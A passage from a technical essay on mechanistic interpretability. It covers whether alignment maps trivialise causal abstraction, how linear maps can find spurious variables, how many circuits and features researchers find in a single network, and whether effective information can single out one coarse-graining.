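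Building such a map requires knowing the algorithm's answer to every swap in advance, so the map contains the algorithm and the network contributes very little. Putnam's definition of A as "r1 or r3" was similar, but his mapping failed as soon as anything changed, while this one survives every test that swaps values between runs. The theorem doesn't cover interventions that set a coordinate to a value no run can produce.

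### Where the assumptions fail

The proof treats activations as real numbers. It requires each coordinate to hold a different number for every possible input, and there are infinitely many possible texts. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 patterns, so no single coordinate in a running network could identify every prompt. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of the second assumption ignores floating-point precision. Strictly, the theorem is about the graph computed over real numbers, not the program on the chip. But finite precision gives researchers little protection against matching a network to an arbitrary algorithm, because they can test only a finite number of swaps, while a 32-bit number has more than four billion patterns and a variable can use several coordinates.

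A network that discards information is a more substantial exception. In the hand-built equality network, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set the whole first hidden layer to zero. An algorithm might store the first input, x1, and compare it with x2 later. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base, copying x1 from (1, 1, 0, 0) should change this algorithm's answer to "unlike", but copying it from (0, 0, 0, 0) should leave it at "alike". The two sources have identical activations in that layer and every later one, so no alignment map, however flexible, can produce both results.

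Such clear refutations are rare in transformers. Each step adds its result to the values it received instead of replacing them, and with random weights, two different inputs almost never produce the same activations.

### Matching untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that one can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues searched for three kinds of map: groupings of raw neurons, linear maps that can rotate or reflect a layer, and non-linear maps computed by a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output.

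They first repeated the equality experiments on lists of random numbers. Linear maps again matched the model with both equalities much better in the first hidden layer than in the third, but non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. So the earlier finding about where the network holds the equalities had depended on the choice of map. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. Simpler maps gradually reached higher scores as training went on.

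In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm was right because they had trained it into the network. Let a, b and c each be true if the two objects in a certain pair are equal. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always have the same value, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers trained one network to hold "a and b" and "b and c" in its second hidden layer. With linear maps, this algorithm scored nearly perfectly in that layer, and the other scored about 75 percent. When they trained a network on the second algorithm, it scored nearly perfectly and the first scored about 65 percent. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100 percent on both networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm each network had been trained on.

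Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the four sizes tested, the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, and those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Before training, when the weights were random, non-linear maps could match the algorithm to all four models almost perfectly. After full training, they could still match it to the two models that had not learned the task, although less accurately.

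These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. To match a network, an algorithm must also agree with it on ordinary runs, but interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap, and a flexible map can produce the right answers on those.

The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. So as the model learns the task, a simpler map is enough to match it to the algorithm.

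The exception was the equality-task algorithm that stores the first object, whose accuracy stayed near 50 percent, about chance, with all three kinds of map. The trained network seems to keep the necessary information, since 1.28 million random inputs never produced the same activations twice, but some of that information is barely usable. In the first hidden layer, the closest activations from different inputs were only about 0.0006 apart, compared with about 0.011 for inputs that differed in one of the equalities. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99 percent accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it couldn't exceed 55 percent even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small for the complicated function the proof requires.

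### The dilemma

Linear maps avoid the triviality result, but anyone who allows only linear maps is assuming that the network stores its variables linearly. If it stores some of them in another way, the search will miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, as well as the magnitude-based scheme in recurrent networks. (The circle is a disputed case, because the linear hypothesis can allow a variable to take up several dimensions.)

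Interpretability researchers faced the same choice when they trained probes on a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, so its success may reveal little about the network. They proposed several ways of weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one.

One argument for linear maps rests on the network's own operations rather than the researcher's convenience. A unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can read a variable stored along a single direction in one step. But a network can also use several layers to decode a variable, and Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why a non-linear system should store information linearly. In the Pythia experiment, the linear maps' scores followed the model's own performance more closely than the non-linear maps' scores did. The researchers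 say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also find variables that play no part in a network's normal computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, begins with a thought experiment about a language model that uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. A copy of the model has one extra neuron, which is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

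Let g be the value of this neuron, and let n be the position along a direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". Suppose n is −0.5 for any singular subject. Then a sentence about a man has (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman has (1, −0.5). Copying g from the second sentence into the first changes nothing, because nothing depends on g. Copying n changes nothing either, because n is the same in both.

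We can now take the diagonal direction halfway between g and n as the variable. The two sentences differ along it because they differ in g. Copying the diagonal value from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both g and n, which gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The swap turns a difference in the idle neuron g into a change along n, which makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

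The same thing can happen whenever one direction separates the inputs and another steers the output. When a linear map copies one coordinate, the activations become

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Here r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the runs, and w is the direction along which it writes the change. A rotation has to use the same direction for both, while a general linear map can use different ones and make the change as large as necessary. *Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists if the two directions aren't parallel and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A rotation can produce a false match too, but the groups have to be further apart because it can't amplify the difference. The man and the woman in the example were far enough apart for this, since the diagonal comes from a simple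 rotation.

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the layer and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, this was enough to make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although nobody had added an idle neuron. Rotations alone produced a weaker effect in that model, but in the older GPT-2 Medium their effect was about as strong as the map's, so limiting a search to rotations may not prevent the problem.

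### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of a verb, so that false match is harmless. Two-digit addition is a more worrying case because the variable is plausible. People who add 27 and 64 on paper get 11 from the last digits, write down 1 and carry 1. Mueller and colleagues had proposed in a benchmark that a language model might also store whether there is a carry. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99 percent of such problems correctly, but attempts to find the variable with rotations had failed.

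The slightly more flexible map appeared to find the carry. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, the swap should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned map usually produced such changes on problems it hadn't seen in training. But the researchers then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each reached an accuracy of at least 96.6 percent, even though no sensible method of addition has a carry worth, for example, 7.

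Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. This suggests that the model hardly uses these dimensions for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A plot of the two dimensions also supports this, because the direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. In a genuine case, where the grammatical number of the subject controls the verb, the two directions lined up. These results don't rule out a carry variable that the model stores non-linearly.

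A false match has to link two directions that are "causally independent", but the paper defines this term only informally, which weakens the argument. It says that two directions are independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if they don't interact in the network's computation, and either is sufficient. The idle neuron is clearly causally independent in this sense, but judging independence is harder in a real network, where almost everything has some effect on almost everything else.

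### Interpretability illusions

An earlier dispute involved the same geometry. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on later layers (one in their null space) with a normally dormant direction that can change the output. They argued that a variable found this way misrepresents the network because it relies on changes in the null space.

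Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a variable can use the null space and still be genuine. The unit y = ReLU(h1 + h2) illustrates their point. Raising h1 by 1 and lowering h2 by 1 has no effect on y, so that change lies in the null space. But raising h1 alone by 1 is the same as raising both by a half and then raising h1 by a half while lowering h2 by a half. Half of this ordinary change is therefore invisible to y, and nobody would conclude that h1 isn't a genuine input to it. (Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers, so the two sides were not separate camps.)

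*Parasite Features* treats these illusions as a special case of its own problem and gives a different reason for rejecting them. On its account, a match is spurious if it joins two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network's normal operation, even if neither is dormant or in the null space. This diagnosis seems better because it explains why the gender variable is spurious without also ruling out h1.

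### Replies to the theorem

Geiger and colleagues hold that a network can implement an algorithm that does little to explain the network's behaviour. On this view the theorem is true and fairly harmless, since it shows only that implementing an algorithm is easy when every translation is allowed. But saying that a network implements an algorithm then conveys very little. Separating good descriptions from bad ones depends mostly on the theory of explanation, which Geiger and colleagues connect with prediction and generalisation.

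Others would restrict the maps, which blocks the theorem's construction because it needs highly non-linear maps. Researchers still have to justify the restriction, and the addition experiment shows that even a strict one can allow false matches.

A further reply is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The Pythia results support this reply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the model with random weights, while non-linear maps still matched the fully trained model perfectly. The earlier apparent success with random weights had probably depended on familiar names.

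Some false matches do generalise, however. In another test for *Parasite Features*, Llama read short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. The learned map made the topic, food or entertainment, control the judgement. The training and test sentences shared no topic nouns or descriptive adjectives, yet on the test sentences the swap still made the target judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that changes its judgement, even though the link between them was false.

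### What the theorem does to realism

The theorem defeats the simplest form of realism about higher-level variables, which counts a variable as real if some alignment map makes a model containing it match the network. By that standard, the variables in both algorithms for the rotated network are real, and so are those in any other algorithm that gives the same answers. A realist could accept all of these variables, but then calling a variable real would tell us almost nothing except that the network solves the task.

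The theorem doesn't refute realism about the graph's own units, because it applies only when the coordinates can be changed. The sum h1 + h2 is still a better summary than the product for predicting ReLU(h1 + h2), and no theorem about alignment maps changes that. ReLU also acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to treat units as special. But the poor matches on raw neurons in the trained equality network suggest that this position is safe partly because it covers so little.

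Facts about lost information also hold whatever map is used. For example, no map can recover x1 from the hidden layers of the hand-built equality network. Such facts are more useful for ruling variables out than for ruling them in, and they are rare in networks that preserve almost all the information in their inputs.

A more promising position treats realism as a matter of degree. It may be possible to map an algorithm onto both an untrained and a trained network, but the map for the trained network is much simpler, and that difference comes from the weights. To defend realism on this basis, someone would have to show that a particular measure of simplicity isn't just a matter of taste.

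*Parasite Features* suggests a further condition, that a variable should have its effect in ordinary runs and not only when a researcher swaps values. The idle gender neuron fails this condition because the graph contains no path from it to the verb, whether or not anyone finds the neuron useful. Instrumentalists have less reason to object to the false match. Copying the diagonal value works if they only want to change "is" to "are", although the subject's gender doesn't help them predict the verb in an unaltered sentence.

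## Do interpretability methods agree on a network's parts?

Interpretability methods often identify different parts in the same network, even when researchers avoid the unrestricted alignment maps of the triviality theorem. Two different accounts can both be true if they describe redundant routes to the same result, or if they describe the same activations in different terms, such as h1 and h2 or their sum and difference. But if two accounts predict different results for the same experiment, at least one is wrong, and a researcher with full access to the network can often find out which.

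### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation of a network's behaviour. If they do, the explanation is identifiable. They used networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

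Many researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its units do, a strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". They ran every possible circuit in the XOR network with all other units and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted each unit's activations. They found 45,543 complete ways to assign gates to the units, an average of about 536 per circuit.

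One unit can support more than one reading. Suppose a unit computes A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts activations above 0.5 as "true" will read the unit as "or", and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will read it as "and". Both readings are valid, because each merges two of the unit's three values. A reading of a whole circuit combines such choices for all its units, so the number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of units.

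The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and searches for units that match its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The network has only six hidden units, so these matches reuse the same units many times.

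As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time, so the circuit counts are too low. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

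Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and strategy but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found for the XOR network are incompatible in this sense, but few make conflicting predictions. Each of the 85 circuits computes XOR on its own, and a circuit with a superfluous unit counts separately from the same circuit without it. Calling one of these circuits *the* mechanism does create a conflict, because it implies that the full network would fail without that circuit. A researcher can test this by deleting the circuit and keeping everything else, but the usual criterion only requires that the circuit work when everything else is deleted.

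Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to give a causal justification for leaving a component out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Others may accept several explanations if each is useful for prediction and control.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

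In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar variety in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their copying task, a prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target.

The parts of these circuits are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary layers. Both are larger than single units. The researchers used an automated search that tests the connections between these parts one at a time. It replaces what a connection carries with what it would have carried on a scrambled prompt, and drops the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

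Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and added a mixed sample as a control. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. The table shows how many connections each pair of circuits shares, as a percentage of all the connections in either circuit. The last column shows a circuit's accuracy on a fresh sample from its own band, relative to its accuracy on the sample used to find it.

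| Model size (weights) | Shared connections, same band | Shared connections, different bands | Relative accuracy on a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 99.0% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 99.8% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 100.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 101.7% |

Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Someone comparing only the diagrams could conclude that a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. If so, the connections found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words.

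To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, these additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found them and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point. In interchange interventions between different bands, the output of the four larger models followed the source run at least 94 percent of the time.

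These tests could have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules. On one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and on another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Using the same methods, they found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both connections and function.

The copying circuits therefore mostly show redundancy. If two connections carry the same signal, removing one makes the other necessary, and a small difference in the example words can determine which one the search keeps. Performance still differed in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words were 92 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, and the pattern did not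 appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement. They did not test whether models treat rare words differently at particular positions in the text or inside a single head.

The choice of scoring method can hide how much of a circuit is missing. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and a circuit includes only one of these connections. Edge-level scoring keeps only that connection. Source-level scoring, which most studies use, keeps all three because they start from the same head. Switching to source-level scoring raised the core's measured accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. With source-level scoring, the largest model's core seemed to do almost the whole task, but its listed connections alone reached only 14 percent of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions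 closed nearly all of this gap.

The circuits agreed much better on the heads that do the copying. Earlier research had traced this kind of copying to heads that attend to the preceding word and to "induction heads", which find an earlier match and copy what came after it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction belonged to the core. The searches kept finding the same heads, even though many of the connections differed from one search to the next. A realist can take some encouragement from this, because the coarser description was more stable than the finer one.

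### Features that depend on the training run

These studies started from the network's own components. Many researchers had come to doubt that neurons, the individual units in a layer, were worth interpreting. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe a possible cause called superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space that spans several neurons.

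A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a long list of features, called a dictionary. Each feature has a direction and, on a given input, a strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once, so most features have a strength of zero on any one input. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

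The answer can depend on the size of the dictionary and on the random values with which training starts. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the network sees five kinds of shape equally often:

| Shape | Activations |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) |
| Square | (0, 1, 0) |
| Large | (0, 0, 1) |
| Red square | (1, 1, 0) |
| Large square | (0, 1, 1) |

Suppose also that the autoencoder has to rebuild these activations exactly while keeping the total strength of its features low, and that every direction has length 1. Features for "red", "square" and "large" are enough to rebuild everything, but a red square needs two of them, with a total strength of 2. A separate feature for red squares would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. If the dictionary has room for four features, the fourth could stand for red squares or for large squares. Both choices are equally good, so which one the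 autoencoder learns depends on its random starting values. With room for five, it can learn both, and its "square" feature is then inactive on red squares and large squares.

The "square" feature can therefore be active on a red square in one run and inactive in another, but both runs rebuild the same activations, so they give the same predictions about everything the network does next. Deleting the feature on a red square changes the activations in the first run and leaves them unchanged in the second. These results are compatible because the two deletions are different interventions with the same name, which becomes clear once researchers specify how each one changes the three activations.

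Real autoencoders rebuild activations only approximately, so two dictionaries may also leave out different things, which can lead to different predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same AI and reported different results. It also describes features that proved vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Using the label to predict when the feature is active would then give wrong answers, so the label is not just another way of describing the same feature.

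A label can predict a feature's activations well and still mislead. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that interpretable features need not be unique or identifiable. A common check measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when it will activate on new text, but these scores can be high even for random structure. Autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. This may be because text is highly structured and a random network preserves much of that structure. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature that activates on a particular word without the network having been trained. Some features in trained networks clearly reflect what the network learned, but an average score does not distinguish them from the rest.

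Joshi and colleagues also point out that the data limit what any method can distinguish. If the sentiment and topic of a set of texts always change together, no analysis of those texts can show whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. The two labels imply different predictions only for texts outside the set, such as a cheerful review on a topic that had always received gloomy ones.

### Returning to single neurons

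A network's computational graph specifies its neurons, so everyone who studies the network starts with the same list, without a second training run. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata helped propose superposition as an explanation but now thinks it was mostly wrong.

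Cammarata now interprets the neuron for cats and cars as detecting a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old description, "cat faces or car fronts", gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, so the two descriptions make different predictions. Checking how the neuron responds to pointed and rounded shapes can show which description is better.

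Cammarata blames much of the earlier confusion on weak tools and on flaws in the architecture of InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but in a version with the same size and training data and a better architecture, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them its two "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

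Cammarata followed neurons through training and argues that many of the remaining mixtures grow by generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". On this account the things a neuron detects are related, whereas superposition would group unrelated things.

Cammarata says that the 90 percent figure depends on how a researcher treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had judged only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions against treating the rise to 90 percent as a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7 percent figure came from an older model, GPT-2 XL. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's newer result for the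 same model, reported by the Hindustan Times, which finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed.

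*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, relies less on judgements about meaning. It groups a neuron's activations by which parts of the network drive them and which parts use them. In a newer Qwen model, most neurons had either a single group or one group that mattered far more than the rest. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

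Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A judge model that read a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the other tests are more informative. Where a neuron was strongly active, values simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The descriptions also helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague phrase that covered every known example would be unlikely to do so well.

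*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to a running total that later layers read. The neuron's activation determines how much of the vector it adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, this neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention the name.

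Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They read these output vectors with the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages measurements of how small changes inside a model affect later values, and that noisy positions in the text can corrupt the average. A better lens might therefore find that neurons mix concepts more or less often than the 1 percent figure suggests.

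The descriptions "adds John" and "active for password tools and Gospels" are compatible, because the first describes the neuron's output and the second its input. The neuron studies also allow for units larger than a single neuron, so researchers could agree about every neuron and still disagree about what combinations of neurons do. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. The trained equality network described earlier matched its algorithm perfectly only after a rotation had combined several neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could take part in something quite different when it is active together with another neuron.

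### When two descriptions are the same

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This is stricter than requiring both to be true of the same network. For example, the unit that computes A + B fits both "or" and "and", but a unit whose activation is 1 whenever at least one input is 1 fits only "or", so the two interpretations are not equivalent.

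Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer from samples. Their method compares two networks without needing a description of either. It makes variants of each network that should still work in the same way, for example by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. It then measures how closely a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.

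In each of n rounds, the method asks whether two variants of the first network are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second network. It then asks the same question starting from the second network. If t is the total number of yes answers, the score is

1 − |t/n − 1|

If variants of the same network are always more similar, both answers are yes in every round, so t is 2n and the score is 0. If the two networks work the same way, the answer should be yes about half the time, so t is about n and the score is close to 1.

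Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. They built a transformer for each algorithm and made 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers alone hardly distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one.

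They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one mechanism and the Pythia models share another. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Unlike the copying circuits, these networks seem to differ in how they compute the answer.

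The test has some of the problems it is meant to solve. To make variants of a trained model, researchers have to know which components they can safely change. For the name task, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits, and a different circuit for the same behaviour could give different variants. The similarity measure is also linear, so two networks could store the same variables but score low because they store them in different non-linear ways.

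Sun and Toneva define an interpretation at a chosen level of detail, because defining "same algorithm" without one led to absurd results. For example, an algorithm that sorts a list in ascending order and one that sorts it in descending order are the same at the level of "sort the list, then check it", but different at a level that specifies the order.

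## Can a measure or a test single out one coarse-graining?

When several accounts of a network are all true, researchers usually choose the one that suits what they want to explain. They could instead use a calculation or an experiment to pick the coarse-graining that carries the most effective information, has the shortest full description, or best predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. If one of these rules singled out a coarse-graining without appeal to anyone's interests, realists would have a reason to call the result a fact about the network.

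### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures how strongly a system's present state determines its next one. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what follows. Effective information (EI) is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about the resulting state. If p_ij is the probability that state i leads to state j, and q_j is the average of p_ij over all i, then

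EI = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log2(p_ij / q_j)

A light switch that controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions, each of which gives a different brightness, has 8 bits.

A network's graph is deterministic, so each state leads to exactly one other, and the formula reduces to −Σ_j q_j log2 q_j. Suppose a system has four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1 and state 4 leads to itself. If the experimenter sets all four equally often, the next state is state 1 three quarters of the time and state 4 one quarter. The EI is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits.

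We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, A, and call state 4 B. A leads to A and B leads to B. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, each result occurs half the time, and the EI is 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain "causal emergence" and would choose the coarse-graining with the highest EI.

The "and" unit described earlier, ReLU(a + b − 1), gives the same numbers. Three of its four inputs produce 0 and one produces 1, so the four inputs give 0.81 bits, while the variable "both inputs are 1" gives 1 bit. In Hoel's deterministic example, which has six "and" gates, the figure rises from 2.43 bits to 3 bits, and both values are three times those for the single unit.

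The gain comes from a change in how often the experimenter sets each state. Because B contains only state 4, setting A and B equally often gives state 4 half of the trials and leaves the other half for states 1, 2 and 3 to share. The experimenter can use those weights without grouping anything:

| What the experimenter sets | Weights | Information about the result |
|---|---|---|
| The four states, equally often | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
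| The two groups, equally often | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| The four states, weighted to match the groups | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit |

The same is true of every coarse-graining. Setting a group of states amounts to setting its members with certain weights, and merging outcomes can only lose information, so some weighting of the original states always does at least as well as the groups.

Hoel accepts this and makes it part of the theory, writing that the choice of model "warps" the distribution of interventions. He compares this to Claude Shannon's channel capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages, which engineers also find by varying how often they send each signal. One objection is that the experimenter imposes the distribution. Hoel replies that nature may also act on a system in statistically regular ways, so some systems may naturally work at a higher level.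 A network's training data or its users' prompts could provide such regular inputs, but they will rarely set the candidate groups equally often, and they aren't part of the graph.

For a network, "equally often" also depends on the coordinates. Suppose an activation h lies between 0 and 10. If all values of h are equally likely, h exceeds 5 in half the trials, but if all values of h² are equally likely, it does so in three quarters. h and h² describe the same activation, and an alignment map can replace one with the other. The experimenter therefore has to choose coordinates before calculating EI, although the calculation was supposed to help choose them.

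In many layers, coarse-graining cannot increase the EI. If n states lead to n different results, the EI is log2 n, and a description with fewer states always has a lower EI. Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence is impossible in such a system but leaves open whether any physical system is like this. Transformers come close, since different inputs almost never produce the same activations, so following the rule would often mean not coarse-graining at all.

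### Criticisms and a revised theory

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that maximising EI can produce variables with ambiguous interventions. Suppose state 1 leads to states 1 and 2 with equal probability. State 2 leads to each of them with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.2, and state 3 always leads to itself. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the EI from 0.73 to 0.76 bits, more than any other grouping. But the effect of setting the system to the merged state depends on whether the experimenter uses state 1, which cannot lead to state 3 in one step, or state 2, which can. Total cholesterol has the same ambiguity, and a coarse-graining like this fails the test of causal abstraction.

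Their other objection is that the result depends on whether one groups the states before or after lengthening the time step. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and states 3 and 4 stay put. Over one step, the four separate states give 1.5 bits and every grouping gives less. Over two steps, states 1, 2 and 3 all end in state 3, so the separate states give only 0.81 bits, while grouping those three gives 1 bit. In a network, the variables selected could therefore depend on whether a researcher measures effects one layer later or two. A defender of the measure can correctly reply that a difference may matter to the next layer and not to the one after, but the researcher still has to choose the layer.

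Dewhurst (2021) concludes in *Causal emergence from effective information* that effective information (EI) supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence, which concerns what investigators know rather than what the system contains. An instrumentalist could accept EI under that interpretation.

Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) revises the theory in response to the criticism of uniform interventions, and because the original picked out only one scale. The new version scores a description by its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. Sufficiency is the probability that a cause produces its effect, and necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs without that cause.

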